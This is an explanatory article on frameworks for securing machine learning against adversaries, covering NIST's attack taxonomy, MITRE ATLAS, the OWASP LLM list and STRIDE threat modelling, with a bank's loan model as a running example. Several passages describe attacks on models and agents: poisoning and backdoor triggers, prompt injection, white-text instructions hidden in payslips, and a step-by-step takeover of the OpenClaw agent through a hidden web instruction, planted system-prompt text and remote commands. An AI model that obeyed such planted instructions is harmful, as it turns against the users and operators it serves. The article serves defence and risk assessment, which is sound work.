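# Frameworks for securing machine learning against adversaries

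## Attacks, threat models and the people a system must serve

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of ways to withstand them. A machine learning system is software that gets its behaviour from patterns in data instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Spam filters, face recognition, credit scoring and chatbots are examples. An adversary is a person, group or program that tries to make such a system fail, leak or misbehave. The field predates the current wave of AI. Researchers were fooling spam filters in 2004 and corrupting the training data of a worm detector in 2006. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,000 papers on the subject from 2021 to July 2024.

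Frameworks make the problem manageable for organisations such as banks and hospitals, which are not going to read 11,000 papers. They are published structures, such as catalogues of attacks, lists of security measures or descriptions of duties, that help an organisation decide which attacks matter, which defences to buy and who is responsible for the result.

### How a model learns, and where an adversary can reach it

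Consider a bank that wants to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its developers gather records of past loans. Each record pairs a list of features x (income, existing debts, payment history) with a label y (repaid or defaulted). The model is a function h with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training means searching for the parameters that make the average error over the n past records as small as possible:

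average error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ grows as the prediction moves further from what happened. The developers then measure accuracy on records they held back from training, and deploy the model. The parameters usually stay fixed after that. The model estimates the probability of default for each new application, and the bank uses that estimate to decide whether to lend.

This procedure leaves an adversary two openings, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explained in *SoK* (2016). First, it assumes that new applications resemble the old records statistically, and an adversary can break that assumption by altering either the records or the applications. Second, it minimises average error, so a model can score very well on the held-back records and still be badly wrong about kinds of applicant that almost never occur, which an adversary will look for. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's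 Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gave the example of a medical insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. The model has to put a patient whose only condition is nearsightedness into one of those categories, because the usual set-up doesn't check whether an input belongs in any of them.

The model is also only one part of a pipeline. In the bank's case, an application form and a credit bureau supply raw data, code turns the data into features, the model produces a score, and another program or a loan officer acts on it. An adversary can interfere at any of these points. NIST's classification covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and leaves attacks on the surrounding servers to ordinary cybersecurity. That division is reasonable for a taxonomy but awkward for the bank because, as Papernot points out,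 a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it.

### Five basic attacks

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. In 2022, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man put on various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Laboratory versions are more mathematical. In a well-known method by Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker works out, for every feature of the input, which direction of change would increase the model's error, and then nudges every feature a small step ε that way:

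x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the error that training was meant to reduce, θ is the model's parameters, and ∇ₓ is the gradient, the list of those directions. Papernot and colleagues report that an accurate classifier of handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Real attackers seem to use gradients less than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 evasion attempts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing any gradients.

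Poisoning is tampering with training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns what the adversary wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to try to train its spam filter to let later malicious mail through. The filter was a natural target because it kept learning from incoming mail. Kearns and a co-author showed theoretically that if an adversary can corrupt a fraction β of the training records, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless β ≤ ε/(1+ε). For 90% accuracy, this means at most about 9% of the records can be corrupted. Crude attacks have needed far more in practice. In one experiment, Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a simple classifier.

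An adversary with a narrower aim needs to poison less of the training data. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and to behave normally otherwise.

Model extraction is copying a model, either by querying it or by stealing its files. Typically, a company pays for a rival's online prediction service, sends it many queries and trains its own model on the answers. Queries alone will not produce an exact copy, but a model that performs about as well can be enough for a thief. Attackers often want the copy for a further purpose, such as studying it to prepare evasion attacks that they then use on the original.

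Membership inference is finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If the model came from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included amounts to knowing their diagnosis. Membership in the training data of a loan model built from a bank's problem debts would likewise reveal that someone once struggled to pay. Training lowers the loss on the records the model has seen, so in the simplest version of the attack, the attacker computes the loss on the target's record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold, typically the average loss on training records.

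Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The attacker places instructions in text that the model reads, so that it follows them instead of its operator's. For example, if someone uses an assistant that reads their email, a stranger can send a message telling it to forward certain emails to an outside address, and the assistant may comply. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text that should only be information can act as a command. NIST calls the attack direct when the user types the instructions and indirect when a third party hides them in a web page or document. In an indirect attack, the user is often the victim.

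Security specialists traditionally sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (the system does what it should) or availability (people can use the system when they need it). The five attacks fit this scheme fairly well, though attackers can use prompt injection for almost any purpose.

| Attack | Stage | What the adversary needs | Property at stake | NIST identifiers, 2025 |
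|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Use | Control of an input, or the ability to query | Integrity | NISTAML.022; .025 for the query-only form |
| Poisoning | Training | Control of some training data, or of the model | Integrity or availability | NISTAML.013, .023, .024 and others |
| Model extraction | Use | The ability to query | Confidentiality | NISTAML.031 |
| Membership inference | Use | The ability to query | Confidentiality | NISTAML.033 |
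| Prompt injection | Use | The ability to query, or control of a document the model reads | All three | NISTAML.018; .015 for the indirect form |

Two terms need care when comparing frameworks. NIST lists both extraction and membership inference under "privacy" because researchers in this field use that word for what the rest of computer security calls confidentiality. "Extraction" in the table means only copying a model by querying it. If a thief downloads the bank's model file from a badly protected server, the bank loses the same asset, but the theft counts as a conventional cybersecurity problem and is not on NIST's list.

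### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, nobody can say whether the loan model is secure, because a model that withstands a dishonest applicant may still be vulnerable to a dishonest employee.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026; SP 2400-102 E2026), NIST's newest classification of attacks, is a draft dated 9 November 2026. It sorts them by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, uses the same categories and explains them.

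An attack's stage is either training or deployment. The attacker's goal is to violate availability, integrity or privacy. Generative systems, which produce text or images, have a fourth category of goal called misuse, which covers attempts to get around an owner's restrictions on a system, for instance to obtain harmful instructions from a chatbot.

Capability describes what an attacker can access or control. For predictive systems such as the loan model, the 2025 edition lists six categories: control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the inputs at the time of use, control of the source code, the ability to send queries, and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction on attackers who can add examples to the training set but cannot choose their labels, as is normal when an antivirus company labels files that anyone may submit. For generative systems,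 the edition adds control of resources, meaning the documents and web pages that a model reads while it works.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries and see the answers. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test, while black-box attacks are the most practical.

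A threat model for the bank might describe a ring of loan brokers who want approvals for clients the bank would otherwise refuse (goal: integrity). They can submit applications and see the decisions (capability: queries and control of inputs). They have no inside information (knowledge: black-box), and they act once the model is in use (stage: deployment). Nearly every entry changes if the attacker is instead a clerk at the company that supplies repayment records. The clerk can poison the training data without filing an application, so checks on applications would not stop them.

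Papernot argues that the brokers' ignorance of the model gives the bank little protection, because an attacker can use queries to train a substitute, find inputs that fool it, and expect many of them to fool the original as well, since different models tend to make overlapping mistakes. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A threat model should also include the resources an attack requires, and here the bank is better off than the owner of an image classifier. Submitting a thousand altered pictures takes almost no effort or money, whereas a thousand loan applications need names, documents and time. The bank loses this advantage if it offers an instant online quote with no identity check.

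### From the 2016 threat model to an index of attacks on agents

The idea of a single threat model for the whole field goes back at least to Papernot and colleagues, who complained in 2016 that work on the subject was scattered across several research communities without a common vocabulary. Their model already had the elements that NIST uses now: attacks at training and at inference (the use of a trained model), white-box and black-box adversaries, and goals under confidentiality, integrity and availability, with privacy as a fourth. It differed from earlier work mainly by covering the entire data pipeline instead of the learning algorithm alone. NIST's scheme resembles theirs in structure, but the earlier classifications of attacks named in its 2025 edition are those of Biggio and Roli and of Suciu and colleagues.

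NIST's own efforts began with a draft, NISTIR 8269, on which its cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, was reviewing comments in late 2020. The AI 100-2 series followed. Its first edition was *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), and the 2025 edition reworked the material on generative AI and added the index of numbered attacks. The numbers let other frameworks refer to a specific attack instead of a term that people use in different ways.

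The 2026 draft builds on that series and, according to NIST (2026), concentrates on attacks against agents, with a separate index for them beside the general one. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model, carries out the actions the model selects, such as running code or browsing the web, and feeds the results into the next prompt. The 2025 edition had a short section on agents and described research on their security as being at an early stage. (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI".) The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026, so its entries may still change.

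Agents have their own index mostly because the same attack does more damage when it targets an agent. A hidden instruction that makes a chatbot write a false summary can make an agent send a file or run a command. Agents also give attackers more ways in. Dehghantanha (2026), surveying work from 2023 to 2025, sorts attacks on such systems into injected prompts, poisoned knowledge bases, abuse of tools and plug-ins, and threats that emerge when several agents interact. Suppose the bank adds an agent that reads applicants' payslips and fills in the features for its loan model. An applicant can now hide an instruction in the payslip as white text on a white background. No test of the loan model alone would reveal the problem, because that model has not changed.

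### Who depends on the loan model

NIST's headings describe the attacker and the system. They have no place for the question of who gets hurt. For that one needs the idea of a stakeholder, meaning anyone with an interest in how the system behaves, and of a security goal, a property that a stakeholder needs to hold under attack. For the bank's loan model the list would look something like this:

- The developer, say an outside firm that licenses the model to several banks, needs competitors to be unable to copy it through queries.
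- The bank, as operator, needs scores that applicants and brokers cannot push upwards, and a service that keeps running during an attack.
- Past borrowers, whose records trained the model, need it to be impossible for an outsider to learn from the model that they borrowed or defaulted. The credit bureau that passed those records on needs the same.
- The loan officer who uses the model needs the score on the screen to reflect the application, and needs a warning when something looks wrong.
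- The applicant needs a decision that rests on their own record and not on someone else's tampering, and needs their documents to stay private.
- The regulator needs records good enough to reconstruct, after an attack, which decisions it affected and who was responsible.

These goals cover more than the overall accuracy of the bank's model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a kind of poisoning that corrupts a model's answers for a single subpopulation, a group of people who share certain features. Suppose an adversary uses it to make the loan model refuse creditworthy applicants from one district. If the district is small, overall accuracy barely changes, and the bank may never notice the profitable loans it has missed. The failure is serious for the applicants, but a bank that based its threat model only on its own losses could omit the attack. A theoretical result shows that no defence can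 rule out this type of attack in general.

Most applicants to a bank want a fair decision, but a few want to cheat, and the bank usually cannot tell them apart beforehand. A detailed explanation of a refusal helps honest applicants correct errors, but it also helps dishonest ones work out which figures to fake. Someone has to decide how much to explain, and a catalogue of attacks is not enough to determine that. Technical choices involve similar trade-offs, because a defence against one attack can weaken protection against another.

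### Three kinds of framework

Frameworks differ in whether they start with what an adversary could do, what protects us, or who must do what.

Threat-modelling frameworks, such as NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of recorded attacks and techniques, are organised around the adversary's actions. Defence-oriented frameworks start from controls, which are named technical or organisational security measures that an assessor can check. Policy-oriented frameworks are built from the duties and processes of organisations.

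The ring of brokers shows how the three kinds of framework differ. With a threat-modelling framework, the bank can identify the attack as black-box evasion and learn how others have carried it out. A defence-oriented framework would give it measures to put in place, such as verifying declared income against an independent source and limiting how many quotes one person can request. Some brokers will still get through these controls, and someone must accept that residual risk. A policy-oriented framework would have the bank name that person and set a date for reviewing the decision.

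The grouping is only a reading aid, and many frameworks fit more than one group. NIST's taxonomy lists mitigations beside its attacks, so it also covers much of the second question. It does not answer the third. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks, and they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the application. They also acknowledge that most mitigations are based on experience, not proof. People adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them. A bank therefore cannot put a list of controls in place once and assume they will keep working.

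Even specialists have not settled who has which duties. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how to handle attacks on AI systems and other incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. With the loan model, a hidden instruction in a payslip could lead to a bad loan, and the firm that built the language model, the bank that connected it and the officer who approved the result might each blame another.

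Cisco (2025) describes the existing guidance as fragmented, a set of partial solutions with different emphases. Cisco sells security products and made this claim in a report presenting its own, more comprehensive framework, so it had a reason to stress the gaps. The description still fits, because the bank needs an answer to all three questions, and a framework built around one of them tends to cover the others in less depth. This makes a combined framework appealing. It links threats, controls and duties, so the bank can go from the brokers' trick to the check that catches it and the manager responsible for it.

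## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of recorded attacks

NIST's taxonomy gives the bank a name for what the brokers are doing. To find out how earlier attackers did it, the bank's security staff would turn to MITRE ATLAS, which MITRE (2023) describes as a public "living knowledge base" of what adversaries do to AI systems. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. ATLAS covers real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses.

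### Tactics, techniques, mitigations and cases

A tactic in ATLAS is the adversary's aim at one step of an attack, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. A technique is a method of achieving that aim. The ATLAS website shows the tactics as columns of a table called the matrix, with the techniques for each tactic underneath. A case study describes one attack as a series of techniques. A mitigation is a measure that can stop a technique from succeeding. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, call mitigations "security concepts and classes of technologies", and the entries are fairly general, including one that amounts to keeping logs of who uses a model.

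A fraud against the Shanghai tax office shows what a case study adds. Two people started the scheme in 2018, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI failures. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought personal details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. They turned these into video and showed it to the tax system's face recognition service through a virtual camera app, which plays a recording to a program that expects a live picture. Prompt Risk DB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS entry, lists this step under the tactic AI Model Access. They then passed the identity check, which is listed under Initial Access with the technique Evade AI Model. In the eighth and last step, listed under Impact, they sent fake invoices.

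The attack is evasion in NIST's terms, but evasion is only one of its eight steps. A bank that considered only altered inputs might overlook the trade in photographs and the camera app, and blocking the app may be easier than detecting the video.

### From a threat matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released in October 2020 with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM and Nvidia. In an earlier Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Security analysts generally regarded attacks on these systems as a problem for the future, so the matrix copied the layout of ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue of conventional cyberattacks that they already used. Microsoft had also found that model theft tended to be a step towards evasion, and that attackers combined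 machine learning techniques with old ones such as phishing. The ATT&CK layout could show both patterns, which a list of separate attacks would hide.

The ATLAS website launched in June 2021. MITRE (2021) took 14 of ATLAS's 16 tactics from ATT&CK. The number of tactics has hardly changed since, and ATLAS has grown mostly by adding techniques and cases.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
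|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | none listed | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| Summer 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | 37 | 68 |

The September figures come from MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and the November ones from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log. A data file that MITRE (2026) released on 27 May has the same 16 tactics and 101 techniques as the last row. The figures for sub-techniques come from Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, and those for mitigations and case studies come from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, which takes them from MITRE's site.

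The number of case studies doubled in about a year, largely because of agents. The September 2025 release, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity, added techniques such as poisoning an agent's memory and changing its configuration. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including JPMorganChase, Citigroup and Lloyds then helped add more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. MITRE now publishes updates every month.

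MITRE also gives techniques a maturity label, based on the evidence behind them. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The bank can use these labels to look first at techniques that criminals have already used.

### An attack on an agent, step by step

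OpenClaw is an open-source agent that carries out tasks across a user's programs and accounts without continuous supervision. In early 2026 security researchers found several ways to take it over, and MITRE (2026) investigated four of them for ATLAS. In one attack, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with a hidden instruction. When OpenClaw read the page, the instruction imitated the markers that control the agent, and the model called a tool that could run any command. A script then added more instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing text the model reads before each task. After that, the attacker could send the agent new instructions from a remote server.

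MITRE gives one set of techniques and mitigations for all four investigations. Matched to the HiddenLayer attack, it looks roughly like this:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the malicious page | Initial Access | Drive-by Compromise | Guardrails; no tool use on untrusted data; limits on permissions |
| The model obeys the hidden instruction and runs a tool | Execution | Indirect prompt injection | Guardrails; no tool use on untrusted data |
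| The script plants lasting instructions | Persistence | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Guardrails; logging; memory hardening; separation of components; limits on permissions |
| The attacker sends orders from a server | Command and Control | None listed | None listed |
| The agent sends out the user's data (a likely next step) | Exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool | Human approval; guardrails; no tool use on untrusted data |

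Guardrails limit what a model may produce and monitor its output. The rule about untrusted data allows the agent to read a stranger's page but not to run commands because of what it read there. Separating components addresses a weakness of OpenClaw, where one agent reads outside material and performs powerful actions using the same memory.

The bank could apply this table to the agent that reads payslips. An instruction that an applicant hides in white text on a white background corresponds to the first two rows. If the agent is only allowed to fill in the fields of a loan application, the later rows don't apply, because it can't run a script or send a file. It could still enter a false income. None of the listed measures compares the payslip with the employer's records, so the bank would have to think of that check itself.

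*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) rates prompt injection, supply chains and abuse of trust between agents among the areas ATLAS covers best. It also points to SAFE-AI, a companion report that links ATLAS threats to US government security controls.

### The OWASP list and how it compares

The other widely used list comes from OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its ranking of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Since 2023 it has published a similar ranking for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. The order, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, is:

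1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency, which means giving an application more power to act than its job requires
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption, where users exhaust the service or run up its costs
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure, a leak of text that the operator gives the model but does not want users to see
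9. Vector and embedding weaknesses, which affect the databases an application searches for material to show the model
10. Improper output handling, or passing the model's output to other software without checking it

Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2025 edition dropped model theft and the 2026 edition kept the same ten categories but changed the ranking of eight. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. OWASP has also had a separate list for AI agents since December 2025, which includes risks such as goal hijacking.

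ATLAS describes what attackers do, while OWASP's list describes the weaknesses that developers leave for them to exploit. The team building the payslip agent could go through the ten risks in an afternoon and find that the agent has permissions it doesn't need. The list would help little with the loan model itself, because it is not a language model.

*Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks* (Ogbanufe and Agrawal, 2026) compares 52 ATLAS case studies with OWASP's ten categories to check how well the two frameworks fit together. It uses directed content analysis, in which researchers fix their categories in advance and then decide which ones each text fits. It finds "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of gap.

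Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases. Such attacks may be rare, or victims may not report them. Some categories also include failures that need no attacker, such as a chatbot misinforming people on its own, and ATLAS catalogues only attacks.

Other gaps concern vulnerabilities specific to one type of input, such as images or sound. The Shanghai fraud is probably an example, because a list for language model applications has no obvious category for a fake face.

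OWASP's categories also leave out the adversary's preparation, while ATLAS has whole columns for it, including Reconnaissance and Resource Development. This difference matters most to people who watch for attacks. If a bank knows that brokers study its public documents and build a substitute model before they apply, it can look for signs of this. A developer fixing a weakness has less need to know. OWASP's current edition maps its risks to ATLAS, which makes it easier to use both, but the mapping doesn't add entries that either one lacks.

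### Whether the attacks called for a better model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argued that most companies should consider other defenses before training a robust model, one that is harder to fool. Robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on inputs that no attacker has altered.

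Their cost model weighs this loss against the attacks prevented. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error on an attack costs cₐ. The expected costs per prediction are:

ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The first term on each line is the cost of errors on honest inputs, and the second is the cost of attacks. The formulas assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model is wrong equally often on attacks and honest inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, the two lines are equal when z = pA. With 95% accuracy and 1% attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using, even before counting the extra cost of training.

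How much accuracy a bank can give up depends heavily on what an attack costs. Raff and colleagues point out that an ordinary borrower may still repay, or a court may force them to, while a fraudster may have moved the money out of reach. If a fraudulent loan costs the bank ten times as much as an ordinary error, the bank can give up about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy under the same formulas, instead of 0.95.

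The paper then reviews eight cases, most of them from ATLAS, to identify what would have prevented each one. It finds a role for robust models in two. In the first, researchers bypassed the antivirus product Cylance by adding strings from its list of trusted software to malicious files. Anyone could buy the product and reverse-engineer it at home, so there was little to do except strengthen the model. In the second, a badly configured server exposed a face recognition company's code and training data. A robust model would have been a second line of defence after basic security.

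They thought the remaining cases called for other measures or none at all. The Shanghai tax office could have asked for fingerprints, or registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key. Researchers had copied a commercial translation service for one pair of languages, but copying all of its more than 100 languages would have meant repeating the attack over 5,000 times, so a thief might as well build a translation system from scratch.

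These judgements were made afterwards, and nobody tested the remedies. In-person registration would also have required every honest taxpayer to visit an office. The paper accepts that such measures create friction, and recommends work on robustness only for governments, companies that supply models to others, and targets that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks.

Most of the cases added to ATLAS since 2023 support the view that the remedy lies outside the model. ShadowRay, which Colter and colleagues describe, was an attack on Ray, software that distributes computing jobs across many machines. One of Ray's interfaces did not check whether a user had permission to submit jobs. Over seven months, attackers used this interface to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency, on machines and computing time worth an estimated $1 billion or nearly that much. A more robust model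 would not have helped against this attack, or with the hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that a researcher found open to the internet, some of which gave access to passwords for other services.

MITRE lists ten mitigations across the four OpenClaw cases. Nine of them limit permissions, protect memory and stored data, keep logs, separate components or require human approval. The tenth, guardrails, is the only one that arguably belongs to the model. ATLAS also has a mitigation called Generative AI Model Alignment, further training to make a model follow safety policies, but MITRE does not list it for any of the OpenClaw techniques.

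However, agents weaken two of the paper's supporting arguments. Raff and colleagues suggested putting a barrier in front of the model, such as requiring a credit card to sign up. That can deter an attacker who has to become a customer. With indirect prompt injection, the customer is honest and the attack arrives in something the agent reads, so the barrier does not deter the attacker.

The paper also predicted that adversaries would avoid attacking models because easier methods were usually available. But attacking an agent can be as easy as writing a sentence on a web page. In another OpenClaw case, researchers hid a malicious prompt in an add-on, or "skill", and exploited flaws in the download site to make the add-on look trustworthy. It passed 4,000 downloads within an hour. In the cost formulas, p may be much higher for an agent than for the systems of 2023.

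Measures outside the model were not always ready, either. Another OpenClaw attack took over a user's computer after the user clicked a single link. It combined the malicious link with a change to the agent's configuration and an escape from its protected environment. In February 2026, MITRE listed the mitigations for all three techniques as "still under investigation". A researcher had exploited a flaw in the software around the model, so the fix would probably still be made there.

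The trade-off that Raff and colleagues described now takes a different form in agents. Making a classifier robust reduces its accuracy, while tightly limiting an agent makes it less useful. If a loan officer has to approve every action of the payslip agent, the bank may gain little over having the officer read the payslips.

### What the catalogue leaves out

ATLAS can only contain attacks that someone noticed and was willing to describe. To make reporting easier, MITRE opened a scheme in September 2024 in which trusted organisations exchange anonymised reports of incidents. Only members learn about the attacks in these reports that never become public case studies.

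The public cases also reflect who has a reason to submit them. Researchers carried out all four OpenClaw attacks. In December 2025, SecurityBrief US reported that ATLAS had accepted an exercise by iProov, a seller of face verification technology, whose red team used face-swapping to attack the remote identity checks that banks rely on. The exercise is relevant to any bank that opens accounts online, but it also helps iProov sell its product. A clerk who secretly sells loan records has no reason to report it to MITRE, and the clerk's employer may not have one either.

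ATLAS does not include every published attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) lists several that were missing at the time. One was attribute inference, which uses a model to deduce a private fact about a person. Another was Rowhammer, which corrupts data in computer memory by repeatedly accessing the cells next to it.

Sixty-eight cases are also very little evidence of how often attacks happen, because nobody knows how many systems were exposed or how many attempts failed. MITRE suggests using maturity as a proxy for likelihood, but a technique counts as "realized" after a single incident, so the label doesn't distinguish a technique used once from one used daily. The older ATT&CK catalogue is somewhat more informative. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), it contains 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, so a security team can ask which groups target its industry and how they operate. The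 four components of ATLAS don't include groups or campaigns.

Other sources disagree about what is common. OWASP still bases its ranking mainly on a community vote, but for the 2026 edition it also analysed 7,714 incidents, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the data differed in places. Prompt injection kept first place despite few incidents (Coker, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) sorted 100 published warnings about flaws in open-source software by OWASP category. Supply chain risks accounted for 44 of them, often because a third-party component let outsiders run commands or did not require a login. Misinformation and the leaking of system prompts did not appear. However, these warnings record flaws in code, not attacks. The bank could reasonably put prompt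 injection first because of the damage it can do, but it shouldn't infer from the ranking that prompt injection will be the attack it sees most often.

Even the size of a recorded loss can be uncertain. MITRE's 2023 leaflet puts the losses in the Shanghai case at more than $77 million, and AVID writes that the fraudsters collected that sum. The South China Morning Post gives $76.2 million as the value of the fake invoices, which may differ from the amount lost.

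None of these figures covers the people whose faces the criminals used. The ATLAS entry treats impersonating them as a way into the tax system and describes the harm as financial. The same problem would arise if an attack made the loan model refuse creditworthy applicants from one district. The ATLAS technique Erode AI Model Integrity would apply, but it would apply equally if the errors cost the bank money and left the applicants unharmed. To protect the applicants, the bank would have to use its own list of stakeholders and check which of them each technique in the matrix could hurt.

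## Three threat-modelling methods tried on one company's system

A catalogue such as ATLAS describes attacks on other people's systems. The bank still has to work out which could happen to its own loan model and payslip agent, and at what point. The usual procedure for this is threat modelling, in which a team describes its system, lists what an adversary could attack and decides what to do about each item.

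### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft, which developed the best-known version, divides the work into five steps: define the security requirements, draw the application, identify threats, mitigate them, and check that the mitigation worked. The drawing is normally a data flow diagram, in which a rectangle stands for a person or system outside the application, a circle for running code, two parallel lines for stored data, and an arrow for moving data. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* adds trust boundaries, dotted lines that show where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different degrees of trust.

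In the bank's diagram, an applicant sends a payslip across a trust boundary to the agent, which writes an income figure to the application database. Other arrows show that figure going to the loan model and the model's score going to the loan officer.

The team then goes through the elements one at a time and asks what could go wrong at each. Microsoft used to ask its staff to brainstorm at this point, and found that they did much better with some structure. The structure is STRIDE, a set of six threats that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg first defined:

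- Spoofing is pretending to be someone or something else, as when a broker logs in as a client.
- Tampering is changing data or code without permission. Someone who breaks into the database and raises an income figure is tampering.
- Repudiation is denying an action, for instance after deleting the log entry that recorded it.
- Information disclosure means that someone sees data they shouldn't, such as another applicant's payslip.
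- Denial of service is using up a system's resources so that other people cannot use it.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining powers that the system did not grant. An applicant's account that can approve loans is an example.

Rules of thumb match the elements to the threats. They match data stores to information disclosure, for example, so the team asks who could read the application database. The team then ranks the threats and chooses mitigations, starting with the worst threat.

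Machine learning changes where the trust boundaries belong. The bank might normally trust a credit bureau it has a contract with, but *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), guidance for Microsoft's own security reviews, advises teams to assume that an adversary has compromised both the training data and its supplier. It also has reviewers ask how they would know if someone had tampered with their data, whether they could go back to an earlier version of the model, and what it would take to make the model turn away legitimate users. The last question would lead the bank's team to consider the attack on creditworthy applicants from one district.

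The same guidance treats membership inference as a matter for privacy staff instead of security staff, so at the bank, protecting past borrowers' interests could fall to a department that wasn't at the meeting.

### STRIDE-AI and the assets of a pipeline

In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani (2021) reworked the method around assets, the things in a machine learning pipeline worth protecting. They concentrated on seven kinds of data: requirements, raw data, labelled data, validation data, augmented data, held-out test cases and the model's inferences. They described how each kind can fail. Developers use validation data, for instance, to decide when to stop training, and a single altered record may be enough to make them stop too early.

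Each STRIDE threat violates a security property, and Mauri and Damiani redefined those properties for models:

| Threat | Property it violates | Definition for a machine learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | The output verifiably came from the model |
| Tampering | Integrity | Unauthorised third parties cannot change or add to the information that the model uses or generates |
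| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Using the model reveals only its input and output |
| Denial of service | Availability | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive the outputs |

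Under the new definition of availability, a loan model can be unavailable even while its server runs perfectly, if poisoning has made its scores meaningless. Read strictly, the definition of integrity doesn't cover tampering by a clerk at the company that supplies repayment records, because the clerk is authorised to edit them.

Confidentiality has a more exact definition. Let f be the labelled training set and F the model trained on it. Remove one record e, put a random record r in its place, and train a second model F′ on the result:

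f′ = f − {e} + {r}

The first model is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. The bank's past borrowers need this because membership inference works only if a person's record affects the model. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour models, fail this test completely. They classify each new case by copying the label of the most similar training record, so anyone who runs the model also holds the training records.

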